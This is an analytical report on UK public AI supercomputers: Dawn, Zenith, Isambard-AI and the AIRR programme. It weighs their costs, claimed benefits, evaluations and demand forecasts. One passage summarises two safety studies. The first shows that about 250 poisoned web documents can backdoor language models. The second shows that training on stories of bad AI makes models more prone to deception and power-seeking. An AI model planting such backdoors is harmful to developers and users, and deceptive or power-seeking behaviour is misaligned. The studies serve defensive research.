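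In an evaluation the government published in November 2026, about two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. This is the users' own judgement, and it doesn't show how much they would have achieved without the machines.

### Did Dawn support 350 projects?

The UK government wrote in its January 2026 press release that Dawn had supported over 350 projects and was "already helping to deliver breakthroughs" in healthcare and environmental modelling. Two weeks later, Narayan gave the same figure for a different supercomputer, telling Parliament that more than 350 projects were running on Isambard-AI as of January.

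Both statements could be true. Calleja counted 65 projects on Dawn in March 2025, so Dawn would have had to add about 285 in ten months to reach 350. It had enough computing time to do so, since 350 awards of 10,000 GPU hours add up to 3.5 million hours, which Dawn can provide in less than five months.

But the two machines together would then have had more than 700 projects, unless some teams used both. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects according to the November evaluation, so companies and public bodies would have had nearly 300. That is possible, especially if the counts cover different periods. A simpler explanation is that officials mistakenly attributed a figure for Isambard-AI, or for AIRR as a whole, to Dawn. The 350 figure is therefore poor evidence that researchers were happy to work with Dawn's Intel chips.

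It is also unclear what the government counted. Dawn's first users came through a call for "pioneer projects" open to researchers across the university, with a deadline of 8 January 2024 (University of Cambridge's *New AI Research Resource* (2023)). A running total for Dawn could include those projects, although they began long before AIRR opened nationally. A team that ran one short test also counts as one project, the same as a team that trained models for months.

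Published papers are a better test of whether the supercomputers have produced "breakthroughs", but it will be hard to count them separately for Dawn and Zenith. The two share an AIRR grant number, so a search for that number will find papers from both.

### Sea-ice forecasts

IceNet, developed by the British Antarctic Survey, the Alan Turing Institute and their partners, forecasts the extent and location of Arctic sea ice. Conventional forecasts come from dynamical models, which calculate the physics of ice, ocean and air step by step and can take hours or days to run. IceNet instead learns from past maps. It uses a U-Net, a type of neural network that shrinks a map in stages to find large patterns, then enlarges it in stages, restoring fine detail at each one.

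The Arctic is warming, so past ice is an imperfect guide to future ice. Fletcher and Bevan's *Under the bonnet at Dawn the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* describes how the researchers accounted for this by first training IceNet on climate simulations that extend into the future, then fine-tuning it on satellite observations. They also plan to retrain it regularly as new data arrive. Retraining needs a supercomputer, but the trained model makes a forecast in seconds and can run on a laptop aboard a ship.

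The original IceNet forecast six months of sea ice and outperformed SEAS5, the seasonal forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, according to *Frequency-Compensated Network for Daily Arctic Sea Ice Concentration Prediction* (2025). Andersson and colleagues published that result, IceNet's best-known achievement, in 2021, more than two years before Dawn took its first users, so it can't be credited to Dawn.

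The team later used Dawn to train a version that produces daily maps for the next three months. Fletcher and Bevan write that training was "significantly faster" on Dawn, but they don't give a time or name the machine used for comparison. Hosking reported that retraining on Zenith improved accuracy, but he didn't give a figure either. The team could measure the improvement by testing the old and new versions on the same years of data, leaving those years out of the training for both.

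Other researchers have since built rival systems. *Physics-Knowledge-Guided Hybrid Neural Learning for Arctic Sea Ice Concentration Evolution* (2026) mentions IceNet and the newer IceMamba, and criticises most models of this kind for having no internal steps that match physical processes. This makes errors harder to explain when the climate shifts, or near the edge of the ice, where ships may most need a reliable forecast.

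Hosking, who leads IceNet, expects its forecasts to help ships save fuel and conservationists protect migrating animals. Fletcher and Bevan report that developers are already building the forecasts into tools for both purposes, but cite no measured fuel savings or benefits to wildlife.

### Cancer vaccines

A personalised cancer vaccine trains a patient's immune system to attack their tumour. Mutations change some of the tumour's proteins. Tumour cells cut proteins into fragments called peptides and display some of them on their surface, held by HLA molecules. Immune cells called T cells can then recognise a mutated peptide as foreign and kill the cell displaying it. To design a vaccine, scientists have to predict which mutated peptides the tumour will display and T cells will recognise.

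Current software mostly predicts each step separately. In early trials, only about one in five of the chosen peptides produced a measurable T cell response, write Bryan, Conway and colleagues, in *What if Every Patient’s Immune System Could be Guided*. Small uncertainties soon add up. If a peptide has to pass three steps, and has a 60% chance at each, its chance of passing all three is only 22%:

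0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

The Oxford-led team wants to replace the separate predictions with a foundation model, a large model that learns from many kinds of data and can be adapted to many tasks. It would learn from the DNA, gene activity, proteins and displayed peptides of tens of thousands of tumours. It might learn to reject a peptide that binds well to HLA but comes from a protein the tumour hardly makes. The researchers also want to choose sets of peptides that work well together. They plan to test the model on many HLA types, because existing data overrepresent people of European descent.

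The cancer vaccine project received 10,000 GPU hours on Dawn. New College, Oxford's *First Year DPhil granted AI supercomputing award to research cancer vaccine* says the project would use public tumour datasets. At 40% of Dawn's peak 16-bit speed, those hours could train a language model with about 10 billion parameters, using the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Biological data may need a different ratio, but the award is big enough for a serious first attempt.

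In the BBC article *AI supercomputer to help cancer vaccine research*, project leader Lennard Lee said the team hoped to "pave the way" for vaccines that had not been possible before. Bryan and colleagues describe the training as under way, but they report no accuracy figures and no vaccine targets found by the model. A journal accepted their article in January 2026, the same month that the government cited the project as an example of Dawn's "real-world impact".

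The Medical Research Council will fund the project's next phase, including equipment to make experimental mRNA vaccines, Dimitrova reports in *Cancer vaccines using AI gets research funding*. The first real test will be whether more than one in five of the model's chosen peptides produce a T cell response.

### Kidney cancer screening

Bill McGough, a PhD student at Cambridge, is using Dawn to train a model to analyse CT scans for kidney cancer. The disease kills about 5,000 people a year in the UK, and many patients have no symptoms until it is advanced. CT scans can find it earlier, but radiologists' time is expensive, and the NHS doesn't screen people at higher risk.

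The model learns from hundreds of scans how healthy and cancerous tissue behave as an injected tracer moves through the body. The scans are taken in several phases, as the tracer lights up one part after another. McGough then compares the model's readings with radiologists' readings of the same scans, and simulates a screening programme.

Fletcher and Bevan report that, in initial findings, the model was as accurate as the radiologists, even on scans made with less radiation or less tracer than usual. They give no error rates, which matter a great deal in screening because most people screened are healthy. McGough hopes to make screening feasible for about 2 million people a year. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of them, about 100,000 healthy people would need further tests. A trial in a real screening programme would have to show that the benefits justify the extra tests.

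### Benefits that are still plans

At Zenith's launch in June 2026, the University of Cambridge wrote that researchers were "beginning to build NHS-scale cancer AI models". More GPUs won't be enough to finish them, because patient records are spread across NHS trusts with their own rules. Bryan and colleagues expect much of the work to be matching data formats, handling consent and getting approval. A programme called FRIDGE is trying to solve part of the problem by setting up secure research areas on national supercomputers, so that trusts keep control of their data.

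Dawn's early plans have also been slow to produce public results. In February 2024 the University of Cambridge described three:

- UKAEA would build a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of its prototype fusion power plant, using data gathered over two decades.
- Peter Coveney of University College London would work towards digital twins of patients, on which doctors could test a drug before prescribing it.
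- Climate scientists would use AI to extend detailed local models of clouds to the whole planet and so improve rainfall forecasts.

Coveney's team built its digital twin of the human circulatory system before it used Dawn. A year later, Fletcher and Bevan still described the fusion work as design in progress. These projects may have produced papers that the university has not publicised, and none could have achieved its main goal in two years. Zenith has had even less time, as it opened to general users only in August 2026.

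### What Isambard-AI has produced

Isambard-AI has over five times as many GPUs as Dawn, and its operator, the University of Bristol, has published more about what users did with the machine. The university describes ten projects from the first year, about 1% of the total. It chose them to show Isambard-AI at its best, so they are weak evidence of what a typical project is like.

Two of the strongest results are in AI safety, AIRR's original purpose. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied data poisoning, in which an attacker publishes harmful text online, hoping a developer will include it in a model's training data. The text can give the model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. The researchers trained models of different sizes and found that about 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor in all of them. Experts had assumed that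 larger models, which train on more text, would need proportionally more, so a model with 20 times as much training text would need 5,000.

The other safety project, by Geodesic Research and the AI Security Institute, tested whether training on stories about dangerous AI makes models more dangerous. The team trained language models from scratch so that it could control all their training data. It added invented news, research articles and fiction that portrayed AI as good or bad. Models trained on the bad examples were more prone to deception and power-seeking, while good examples had the opposite effect, even when they made up only 0.1% of the data. OpenAI has since used Geodesic's synthetic data in its own experiments.

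Both studies needed a large machine because the researchers had to repeat a model's early training under different conditions, and early training is the stage that uses the most computing power. The other projects varied widely in how much computing power they used.

| Project | GPU hours | Result so far | Next aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish (University College London) | Over 500,000 | Models in development, with tests of how much they memorise | Methods that other countries can copy |
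| Understanding first-person video (Bristol) | 180,000 | Models that recognise how a person performs a task | Prompts for people with dementia |
| Financial forecasting (Manchester and University College London) | 50,000 | Over 600 models, which beat general-purpose forecasters on financial data | Similar tests in energy, health and weather |
| Air pollution (Manchester) | 384 | UK maps with detail of 2–3 km, in minutes instead of days | Street-level maps for any city |

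The air pollution project needed only one eight-GPU node for two days because the team adapted a weather model that Nvidia had already trained. That is less than 4% of the computing time in a Gateway award.

### What companies have done

Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models of the brain, has one of the largest awards, a million GPU hours. It is looking for signs of dementia in fragments of brain-cell material that leak into the blood. Doctors can usually examine brain tissue only after death, so a reliable blood test would be a major advance. The University of Bristol says the company's first model, Pleiades 1, can already diagnose Alzheimer's disease from a blood test, but gives no accuracy figure. The university credits Isambard-AI only with training the successor, Pleiades 2, which the company hopes will identify about 25 subgroups of the disease.

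The published figures for Pleiades 2 seem inconsistent. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 80 trillion tokens normally takes about 4.8 × 10^25 operations. At 40% of the machine's 16-bit peak, a million GPU hours provides about 1.4 × 10^24, about one thirty-fourth as many. The model may use only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, a common way to reduce computation. Or the full dataset may contain 80 trillion tokens, and the model may have read only part of it.

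Doubleword, another company, uses Isambard-AI to run trained models. According to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, the company does so at 90–95% lower cost than other leading providers, and loads models 70 times faster. The faster loading is a technical gain that would also help on other machines. The saving is harder to interpret because it depends on the price Doubleword assigned to GPU hours that the government may have given it for free.

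Manufacturers seem to be making slower progress. NCC, the engineering research centre that houses Isambard-AI, sees great potential for AI in design and production, but warns in *Isambard-AI one year on* (2026) that industry is "a long way from plug-and-play solutions". NCC has good reason to promote the machine it hosts, so its caution is more convincing than another success story would be.

### The London Economics evaluation

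In February 2025 the government hired London Economics to evaluate AIRR. The contract was worth £265,224 and ran until 30 March 2026, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site. The consultants had to find out what had worked in setting up the programme and whether it had led to more science, a skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI. The government's contract notice describes AIRR as a £250 million project but doesn't explain how that figure relates to the £300 million budget.

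BIST published the consultants' report in November 2026 as the *Baseline evaluation of the AI Research Resource (AIRR)*. It covers AIRR's set-up and first phase of operation. AIRR opened nationally in July 2025, so the consultants could have observed at most about eight months of full service before their contract ended. Zenith, the machine that the £36 million bought, had not opened by then, so none of the findings apply to it.

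Salmon reports that London Economics judged the early programme a success and called the speed of its set-up "remarkable" for government infrastructure. Users reported innovations and new products and services, and the consultants also found that staff had gained skills and that universities and companies were working together more easily.

The consultants found that capacity met demand at first but was starting to look tight. The University of Bristol says every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. Both can be true, because applicants can ask for more hours than a call offers while other parts of the machine stand idle, and some successful applicants don't use all their hours.

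The two-fifths figure may be too high. Salmon doesn't report how many users answered the survey or what share of those invited they made up. If half of all users replied, and none of the others had produced an innovation, the true share would be one-fifth. "Innovation" could also mean anything from a piece of shared code to a product on sale, and users who hope for another award have a reason to interpret it generously.

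Even with an accurate answer, we would not know what users would have done without the supercomputers. McGough compares Dawn with a laptop, and the University of Bristol writes that one heart-disease simulation would take 50 years on a standard research computer. Most teams would instead have rented cloud GPUs, used a university cluster, tried a smaller model or dropped the project.

AIRR probably made the most difference to projects that needed a lot of computing time. At an assumed £3 per GPU hour, the air pollution team could have rented its 384 hours for about £1,150, so it would very likely have gone ahead without AIRR. The half a million hours for the British language models would have cost about £1.5 million, which few university teams could afford.

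### Six pounds for every pound

BIST published a companion report on the economic return from the UK's broader investments in AI computing. Its central estimate is that every £1 of public money returns £6. Salmon doesn't give the range around that figure or explain how the analysts calculated it and what they assumed would have happened without the spending. Without those details, the estimate is only weak evidence of the return.

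London Economics also studied ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) puts the benefits at over £4.2 billion in five years. The costs were about £100 million for the machine and £400 million in research funding, which gives a return of £8.30 for every £1. The return depends heavily on which costs are counted. Without the research funding, the same benefits would have given a return of about £42 for every £1.

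Academic research accounts for £3.7 billion of the benefits, or 88%, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Supercomputer delivers £8 for every £1 spent*. Such benefits can't be looked up in company accounts, so economists often estimate them by multiplying research spending by a ratio from earlier studies of how much public research raises productivity elsewhere in the economy. An estimate like this reflects what research has achieved on average in the past, and would hardly change if the projects on a particular machine failed. The £6 figure may come from a different method.

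They also had to decide how much research would have gone ahead without public machines. If the £6 makes no allowance for this, and a third of the benefits would have come anyway, the true return is £4. If five-sixths would have come anyway, the public only gets its money back. UKRI's *ARCHER2 High Performance Computer Evaluation, Nov 2025* compares the machine with two alternatives, which lets readers see how much the answer depends on the assumption.

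The £6 is an average for a much larger set of investments, so Zenith's £36 million won't necessarily return £216 million. Zenith may do better than the average, because it adds capacity just as demand is beginning to exceed supply, or worse, if users lose a lot of time adapting their code to AMD's chips.

### The case for an early evaluation

London Economics could not have measured AIRR's effect on medicine or the economy in its first year, but there were good reasons to start the evaluation early. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) advises officials to plan an evaluation as early as possible, while they are still designing the programme. Researchers can't reliably reconstruct a programme's starting point years later. By starting early, they can also interview the people who built the machines before those people forget the details or change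 jobs. The evaluation cost only about 0.1% of the £250 million programme, and its warning about capacity came in time to affect later decisions.

The next evaluation could measure the effect of access much better, because UKRI already chooses some Gateway projects by lottery. Researchers could compare winners and losers from the same tier with the same experience of AIRR, counting their papers, products and follow-on grants over two or three years. If 40% of the winners and 30% of the losers produced something new, access would account for about 10 of the winners' 40 percentage points.

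The comparison would be imperfect because losers can apply again, so some would get access later and the gap between the groups would understate the benefit. Gateway awards are also small, so the results might not hold for awards of a million hours. But UKRI could start now at little cost by keeping a record of each draw and asking applicants to agree to a follow-up survey whether they win or lose.

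## How far does £36 million go against the UK's need for computing power?

The £36 million paid for Zenith, at about £62,500 per GPU. That is good value for its speed by AIRR's standards. Zenith provides about 1.4% of the capacity the government wants AIRR to have by 2030. Its share of the UK's total need is much harder to estimate, because the latest government-commissioned forecast implies far more computing than the country's data centres could power.

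No public machine in the UK, including Zenith, can train the largest AI models in a reasonable time. Some critics conclude that the government should build on a much larger scale. Others say that most researchers need easier access to modest amounts of computing. The government plans to rent part of AIRR's capacity from cloud companies.

### What each GPU cost

If Zenith has 72 nodes, each one cost £500,000. With eight GPUs in a node, that makes:

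£36,000,000 ÷ 576 = £62,500 per GPU

The figure falls to about £53,600 if Zenith has 84 nodes, like Sunrise. The table shows the same calculation for AIRR's other machines.

| Machine | Public money | GPUs | Cost per GPU | Peak 16-bit petaflops per £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenith | £36 million | 576 (probable) | £62,500 | 40 |
| Isambard-AI | £225 million | 5,448 | £41,300 | 24 |
| Dawn | £75 million (reported) | 1,024 | £73,200 | 11 |

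A Zenith GPU cost one and a half times as much as an Isambard-AI GPU but is about two and a half times as fast at 16-bit calculations, so the government got about 1.7 times as much AI computing per pound. Much of that gain comes from buying later, since the design of Isambard-AI's Nvidia H100 is three years older than that of Zenith's AMD MI355X. Isambard-AI also needed a new data centre, and its £225 million may include building work that Zenith did not require. The two machines are much closer in value for 64-bit simulations, with about 1.3 peak petaflops per million pounds for Zenith and at least 1.1 for Isambard-AI.

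How much of the £36 million goes on Zenith's hardware depends on which running costs the grants cover. Six specialists at £80,000 a year would cost £2.4 million over five years, or only about £4,000 of the £62,500 per GPU. Electricity would cost about £3 million a year if Zenith draws 1.2 megawatts (the upper estimate based on Sunrise), cooling adds 14%, and the price is an assumed 25p per kilowatt-hour. Over five years, that would use £15 million of the £36 million and leave about £36,500 per GPU for everything else. The university may well pay for electricity from another budget, so £62,500 is best read as the public cost of a GPU in service, with or without its electricity.

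### Zenith's share of the 2030 target

In its July 2025 roadmap, DSIT promised over £1 billion to raise AIRR from 21 AI exaflops to 420 by 2030. Zenith has about 5.8 AI exaflops, counted at 8 bits with sparsity, so its share is:

5.8 ÷ 420 = 1.4%

This is the most generous count. If Dawn closes, AIRR loses 1.7 exaflops and the net gain is about 1% of the target. If AIRR gets only 44% of Zenith's time, matching DSIT's share of the funding, Zenith contributes 0.6% of the target.

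Some of the new money has to go towards replacing old machines. DSIT wrote in the roadmap that most of the UK's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months, or by about January 2027. DSIT also described the existing system as routinely oversubscribed and split between machines that serve single disciplines.

Isambard-AI and Zenith together have about 27 AI exaflops, so AIRR needs about 393 more to reach its target. That would take 68 more Zeniths, which would cost £2.4 billion at the price of the first. To reach the target with £1 billion, DSIT would have to pay about £2.5 million per exaflop. Zenith cost £6.2 million per exaflop and Isambard-AI £10.4 million.

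The price of an exaflop fell by 40% between those two purchases, which were about two years apart. If it keeps falling at that rate, an exaflop will cost about £3.7 million in late 2027 and £2.2 million in late 2029. DSIT could therefore meet the target if it buys most of the capacity late, although two purchases are weak evidence of a trend. DSIT does plan to spend more towards the end, and expects annual investment to reach over £300 million in 2029, enough for eight Zeniths.

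The roadmap does not specify the precision of an AI exaflop, so DSIT could also reach 420 more easily by switching to 4-bit figures. That would double the apparent capacity of new machines without giving researchers any more computing power. A fair check on the target in 2030 will have to use 8-bit figures, as the starting point of 21 did.

### What the government has commissioned since

In June 2026, the Prime Minister announced AIRR's next machine, the £750 million system with mixed chips. DSIT wants the first phase to open in early 2028, using up to 10 megawatts, and the full service to follow in the 2029–30 financial year, using 20 to 30 megawatts. The budget includes a £150 million "advanced market commitment", a promise to buy novel chips, which gives their makers a reason to finish developing them. DSIT was still looking for a host in August, so the search for a site could delay the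 project.

Zenith provides about 4.8 AI exaflops per megawatt. At that rate, the new machine's 30-megawatt power limit would allow about 145 AI exaflops. The machine would have to be 2.7 times as efficient as Zenith to supply all the missing 393. Chips bought in 2028 or 2029 may be that efficient, especially if many are specialised for running trained models. But such chips are often poor at training, so researchers who need to train models could get much less from the expansion than a twentyfold increase suggests.

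If the £750 million comes out of the roadmap's roughly £1 billion, about £250 million remains for everything else, including DSIT's part of Zenith and an AIRR cloud service. DSIT asked suppliers for a flexible cloud system to add to the existing machines in *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025), a notice published two months before the Zenith announcement. As of July 2026, it still described the service as a future addition.

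The Edinburgh supercomputer also has a budget of up to £750 million, but it is separate from AIRR. It will replace ARCHER2 and run conventional simulations as well as AI. DSIT planned to open it in 2027, with enough power to have ranked among the world's top five machines in 2025. According to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026), workers had completed the building's frame by September 2026. An opening in 2027 leaves little time to finish the building, then install and test the computer. Dawn, a far smaller machine, took a year and a half to reach full service.

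These dates make Zenith more important than you would think from the 1.4% figure. It is the only new AIRR supercomputer due between the summer of 2025 and early 2028. For about 18 months after Zenith's first users arrived, the only additions to Isambard-AI's capacity will be Zenith, which adds about 27%, and whatever cloud time DSIT buys.

### The Technopolis forecast

A target shows what the government plans to supply, which may be far from what users need. To estimate the need, DSIT hired the consultants Technopolis to add up the requirements of individual users in a "bottom-up" analysis of demand. The £162,290 contract ran for four months from December 2025, according to a notice by DSIT (2025). BIST has since published the results as *Quantifying artificial intelligence (AI) compute user demand*.

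*UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, by Technopolis & London Economics, surveyed people who use AI computing about their current use of GPUs, expected growth and barriers to access. It also analysed five years of data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, to see which disciplines mention AI more often.

Anyone who used AI computing could answer the survey. techUK, the trade association for technology companies, told members in its *Call for input* that their answers would help shape the country's AI infrastructure. People who wanted more public computing therefore had a good reason to reply and to predict high demand. Salmon reports that Technopolis warned that the sample probably gives too much weight to current users of national machines. If so, the survey probably overstates how much the country relies on those machines.

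Salmon puts current demand at 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year, measured in hours on Nvidia's H100, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. That is roughly a thirtyfold increase, or a doubling every year for five years. National programmes meet about 15% of today's demand.

These figures don't fit together. A GPU that never stops runs for 8,760 hours a year, so the low estimate of current demand requires:

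33,000,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 3.8 million GPUs

The high estimate requires 4.6 million H100s. Each can draw 700 watts, so the chips alone would need about 2.6 gigawatts under the low estimate and 3.2 under the high one, excluding the rest of each server and its cooling. DSIT's roadmap implies that all the UK's data centres had about 2 gigawatts of capacity in 2025. British users can rent GPUs abroad, but the national programmes run mostly on machines in the UK, so their share of the estimates is even harder to explain.

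Fifteen per cent of 33 to 40 billion hours is 5 to 6 billion hours. If Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith ran nonstop, they would supply about 62 million hours a year, roughly one-hundredth of that amount. Other public machines add some capacity, but far less than the missing 5 billion hours. If AIRR's 62 million hours made up the whole 15%, total demand would be only about 410 million hours.

One possible explanation is that the 15% is an average that counts every user equally. Suppose nine university teams each get all their 1,000 hours from AIRR and one company uses 10 million hours in the cloud. AIRR then serves 90% of the users but supplies less than 0.1% of the hours. The consultants may instead have scaled up the answers of a few large companies to the whole economy, which could greatly magnify a small error. Somebody may also have confused units, but writing "billion" for "million" would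 not be enough to explain the problem, because AIRR alone can supply more than 40 million hours.

The forecast for 2031 raises the same doubt. It is equivalent to about 126 million H100s running nonstop. The chips would draw 88 gigawatts, while Britain's entire electricity demand on a cold winter evening is below 50 gigawatts. Future chips will be more efficient, but they would have to be about 15 times as efficient as the H100 to fit within the 6 gigawatts of AI data centres that DSIT thinks the UK will need by 2030.

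Writers should attribute the figures to Salmon and check them in Technopolis's report before using them. The growth rate may be more reliable than the totals, since an error that affects both years by the same proportion cancels out. If demand grows thirtyfold and DSIT meets its target of increasing national capacity twentyfold, the national share will still fall from 15% to 10%.

The forecast leaves Zenith's share of demand very uncertain. Its 5 million hours a year are equivalent to about 13 million on an H100. That is about 0.04% of the low estimate of demand, but 3% of the 410 million hours implied by AIRR's supply. The UK government's *Compute evidence annex* sets out a second official model, a method from the consultants McKinsey for estimating supply, demand and the gap between them. If officials expressed both models in the same unit, readers could see where the estimates diverge.

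### Public machines in Europe and company clusters

Several European countries have public machines much larger than Zenith. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the type used in Isambard-AI. Alps, in Switzerland, has 10,752 of these chips. Companies have built much larger systems. By 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus, its first site in Memphis, Tennessee, and the largest company sites have grown since.

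The table counts every Nvidia GPU at the H100's 8-bit speed with sparsity, so the figure for Colossus is approximate.

| Machine | GPUs | AI exaflops | Compared with Zenith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenith | 576 | 5.8 | 1 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 21.6 | 3.7 times |
| Alps | 10,752 | 43 | 7 times |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 95 | 16 times |
| Colossus (2025) | about 200,000 | about 790 | 136 times |

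The UK's position in computing slips whenever it stops buying new machines. Salmon reports that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the TOP500 ranking in the year to November 2026. Even if AIRR reaches 420 AI exaflops in 2030, it would have about half the capacity Colossus had in 2025.

Germany's JUPITER supercomputer suggests that larger machines cost less per unit of computing power. Its budget is about €500 million (£430 million), including roughly six years of operation. That comes to about £4.5 million per AI exaflop, compared with £6.2 million for Zenith, even though JUPITER uses older chips. A large order gives the buyer more power to negotiate, and one building and one team of engineers serve the whole machine.

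British researchers can apply for time on some of Europe's large machines because the UK belongs to EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership that helped pay for JUPITER. They compete with applicants from the other member countries, and the British government cannot reserve the machines for its own priorities.

The largest cloud companies committed over $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025, according to DSIT's roadmap. That averages about $34 million an hour, so these companies committed as much as Zenith cost in less than an hour and a half. DSIT accepts that it can't compete on this scale and says that public machines will be only a small part of the UK's total capacity.

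### The case for building bigger

Critics who say Britain has too little computing power are mostly concerned with the whole economy. The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, predicts a serious shortage over the coming years in its strategy *Sovereignty, Security, Scale*. It wants the government to reform planning and energy policy because private companies cannot otherwise build fast enough. Sherman (2026), in *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, argues that to build competitive businesses, the UK needs control over its own computing as well as partnerships with AI companies.

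Members of Parliament have similar concerns. At a hearing in April 2026, Sarah Edwards, who chaired it, said that the UK's computing capacity was growing but remained well behind the United States and China, which limited its ability to train large models (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). In November the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into whether the UK can build enough computing infrastructure for its plans. It will look at electricity costs, grid connections and access to advanced chips, according to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026).

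Some laws treat a model as "frontier" if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it. Running at 40% of its 16-bit peak with no other users, Zenith would need about five and a half years to do that many, and the model would be several generations out of date by then. Isambard-AI would need a year and a half, and a cluster of 200,000 H100s about two weeks.

This is a good argument against presenting Zenith as a way to compete with the leading AI companies. It has little bearing on whether the £36 million was well spent, because the government bought the machine for research projects that need far less computing power. Moving the money into private data centres would have helped those projects only if someone had also paid for researchers to use the centres.

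The complaint about scattered spending applies more directly. The government appears to have put about £92 million into Zenith and the three other university machines in the National Compute Resource. At Zenith's price per GPU, that money would have bought one machine with about 1,470 GPUs, and a single project could have used two and a half times as many at once as on Zenith. But that machine would have had only about a quarter as many GPUs as Isambard-AI, and scientists whose programs run on CPUs would not have gained the new capacity in Edinburgh and at UCL.

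Spreading machines across sites also means researchers have to learn a new system whenever they switch machines. DSIT plans to make this easier with AIRRPORT, a single website where users will be able to submit jobs, manage data and move work between AIRR's machines. Researchers will still have to adapt their software to different chips, which is the harder part of moving between Isambard-AI and Zenith.

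### The case for wider access

The consultancy Technopolis states the opposite view most clearly. In the passage that Salmon quotes, it calls AI "a cross-disciplinary tool, not a specialist one" and expects future demand to come from many fields. A government that accepts this should care more about how many people can get time on its machines than about the size of its largest one.

Their most striking evidence is that the arts and humanities had the fastest growth of any field, at more than 200% in five years. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the field probably started from a low level, so a modest number of extra papers produces a large percentage. The researchers also counted references to AI rather than computing use, so their figures could include philosophy papers about chatbots that didn't need a GPU.

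The survey provides better evidence. Almost half of users work on local or private clusters, while academics get just under a third of their computing from national facilities. Even allowing for the sample's bias, this suggests that universities depend on public machines more than companies do, since companies use commercial clouds heavily. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that academics are turning to the private sector as their computing needs grow. Academics without a grant to pay for private computing have fewer choices.

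Small awards can support useful research. The air pollution team at Manchester needed only 384 GPU hours on Isambard-AI for its maps of the UK. The largest award in the 2026 open call, at 1.4 million hours, equals 140 full Gateway awards. Whether one large project is worth more than 140 small ones depends on the project. The data-poisoning study, for instance, would have been hard to split into small awards.

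DSIT has tended to favour large projects. Its principles for allocating AIRR time include "Big bets over small wins" and "Inclusivity, but not equality", meaning that anyone may apply but DSIT will not spread capacity thinly. Zenith's current role fits the case for access better, because UKRI offers it through the two routes with the smallest awards and keeps the large projects on Isambard-AI. With 576 GPUs, Zenith is well suited to the smaller projects.

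Access also depends on people who can help new users. When DSIT published the roadmap, UKRI announced over £59 million for skills, training and wider access to computing, more than the cost of Zenith. This included £9 million for five networks of technical specialists. Charlotte Deane, who leads on digital infrastructure at UKRI, said the aim was to let researchers "access and exploit" the best facilities.

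UKRI is also trying to reduce the need for large machines. In June 2026 it announced £60 million for two AI laboratories, led by University College London and the University of Oxford. One will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and the other will look for ways to train AI without huge central computers. If they succeed, each GPU hour on a machine like Zenith will produce more research. But methods that need less computing power may also attract new users, so total demand could still rise.

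### Own machines or cloud credits?

The government is the main advocate of using more cloud credits, though hardly anyone in this debate wants them to replace public supercomputers altogether. DSIT argues in the roadmap that its own machines are best for training, where many GPUs must exchange data quickly, and that clouds are better for running finished models and for sudden peaks in demand. BIST's July 2026 pilot of credits for small companies put part of that plan into practice.

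With credits, a company can start without waiting for the government to build anything, choose chips its software already supports, and stop when the work is done. The government also avoids owning hardware it may want to replace as quickly as Dawn's.

The cost depends mainly on how busy a public machine is. If Zenith runs for five years and its GPUs are in use 90% of the time, each of them provides about 39,400 hours:

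£62,500 ÷ 39,400 = £1.59 per GPU hour

Electricity adds about 60p if the grants don't cover it, for a total of about £2.20. At an assumed cloud price of £3, Zenith is cheaper as long as its GPUs are busy at least 60% of the time. At £2, renting would be cheaper even if they were always busy. Cloud prices for a given chip usually fall as newer ones arrive, so Zenith's advantage is likely to be largest in its first years. Delays and software faults in the early months are therefore more expensive than the same problems would be later.

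The comparison leaves out some costs on both sides. Cloud companies may charge extra for storage and for moving data, while a university has to provide a building and staff. Owning a supercomputer also builds expertise that buying cloud credits does not. The engineers at Cambridge have used their experience with Dawn to design Zenith and Sunrise.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, has compared models of public computing and warns that some could subsidise dominant companies without reducing the country's dependence on foreign suppliers. The risk is especially high with cloud credits, because the money goes straight to existing providers, and most of the largest are American. Buying a machine only partly avoids the problem, since Zenith's £36 million also went largely on American technology.

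The institute recommends that governments protect their computing plans from industry lobbying and consider attaching conditions to access. DSIT could require suppliers of credits to let customers move their data and programs elsewhere for free. It could also ask teams given time on Zenith to publish the changes they make to run their software on AMD's chips, so that the next team with the same problem could spend its three months on research.
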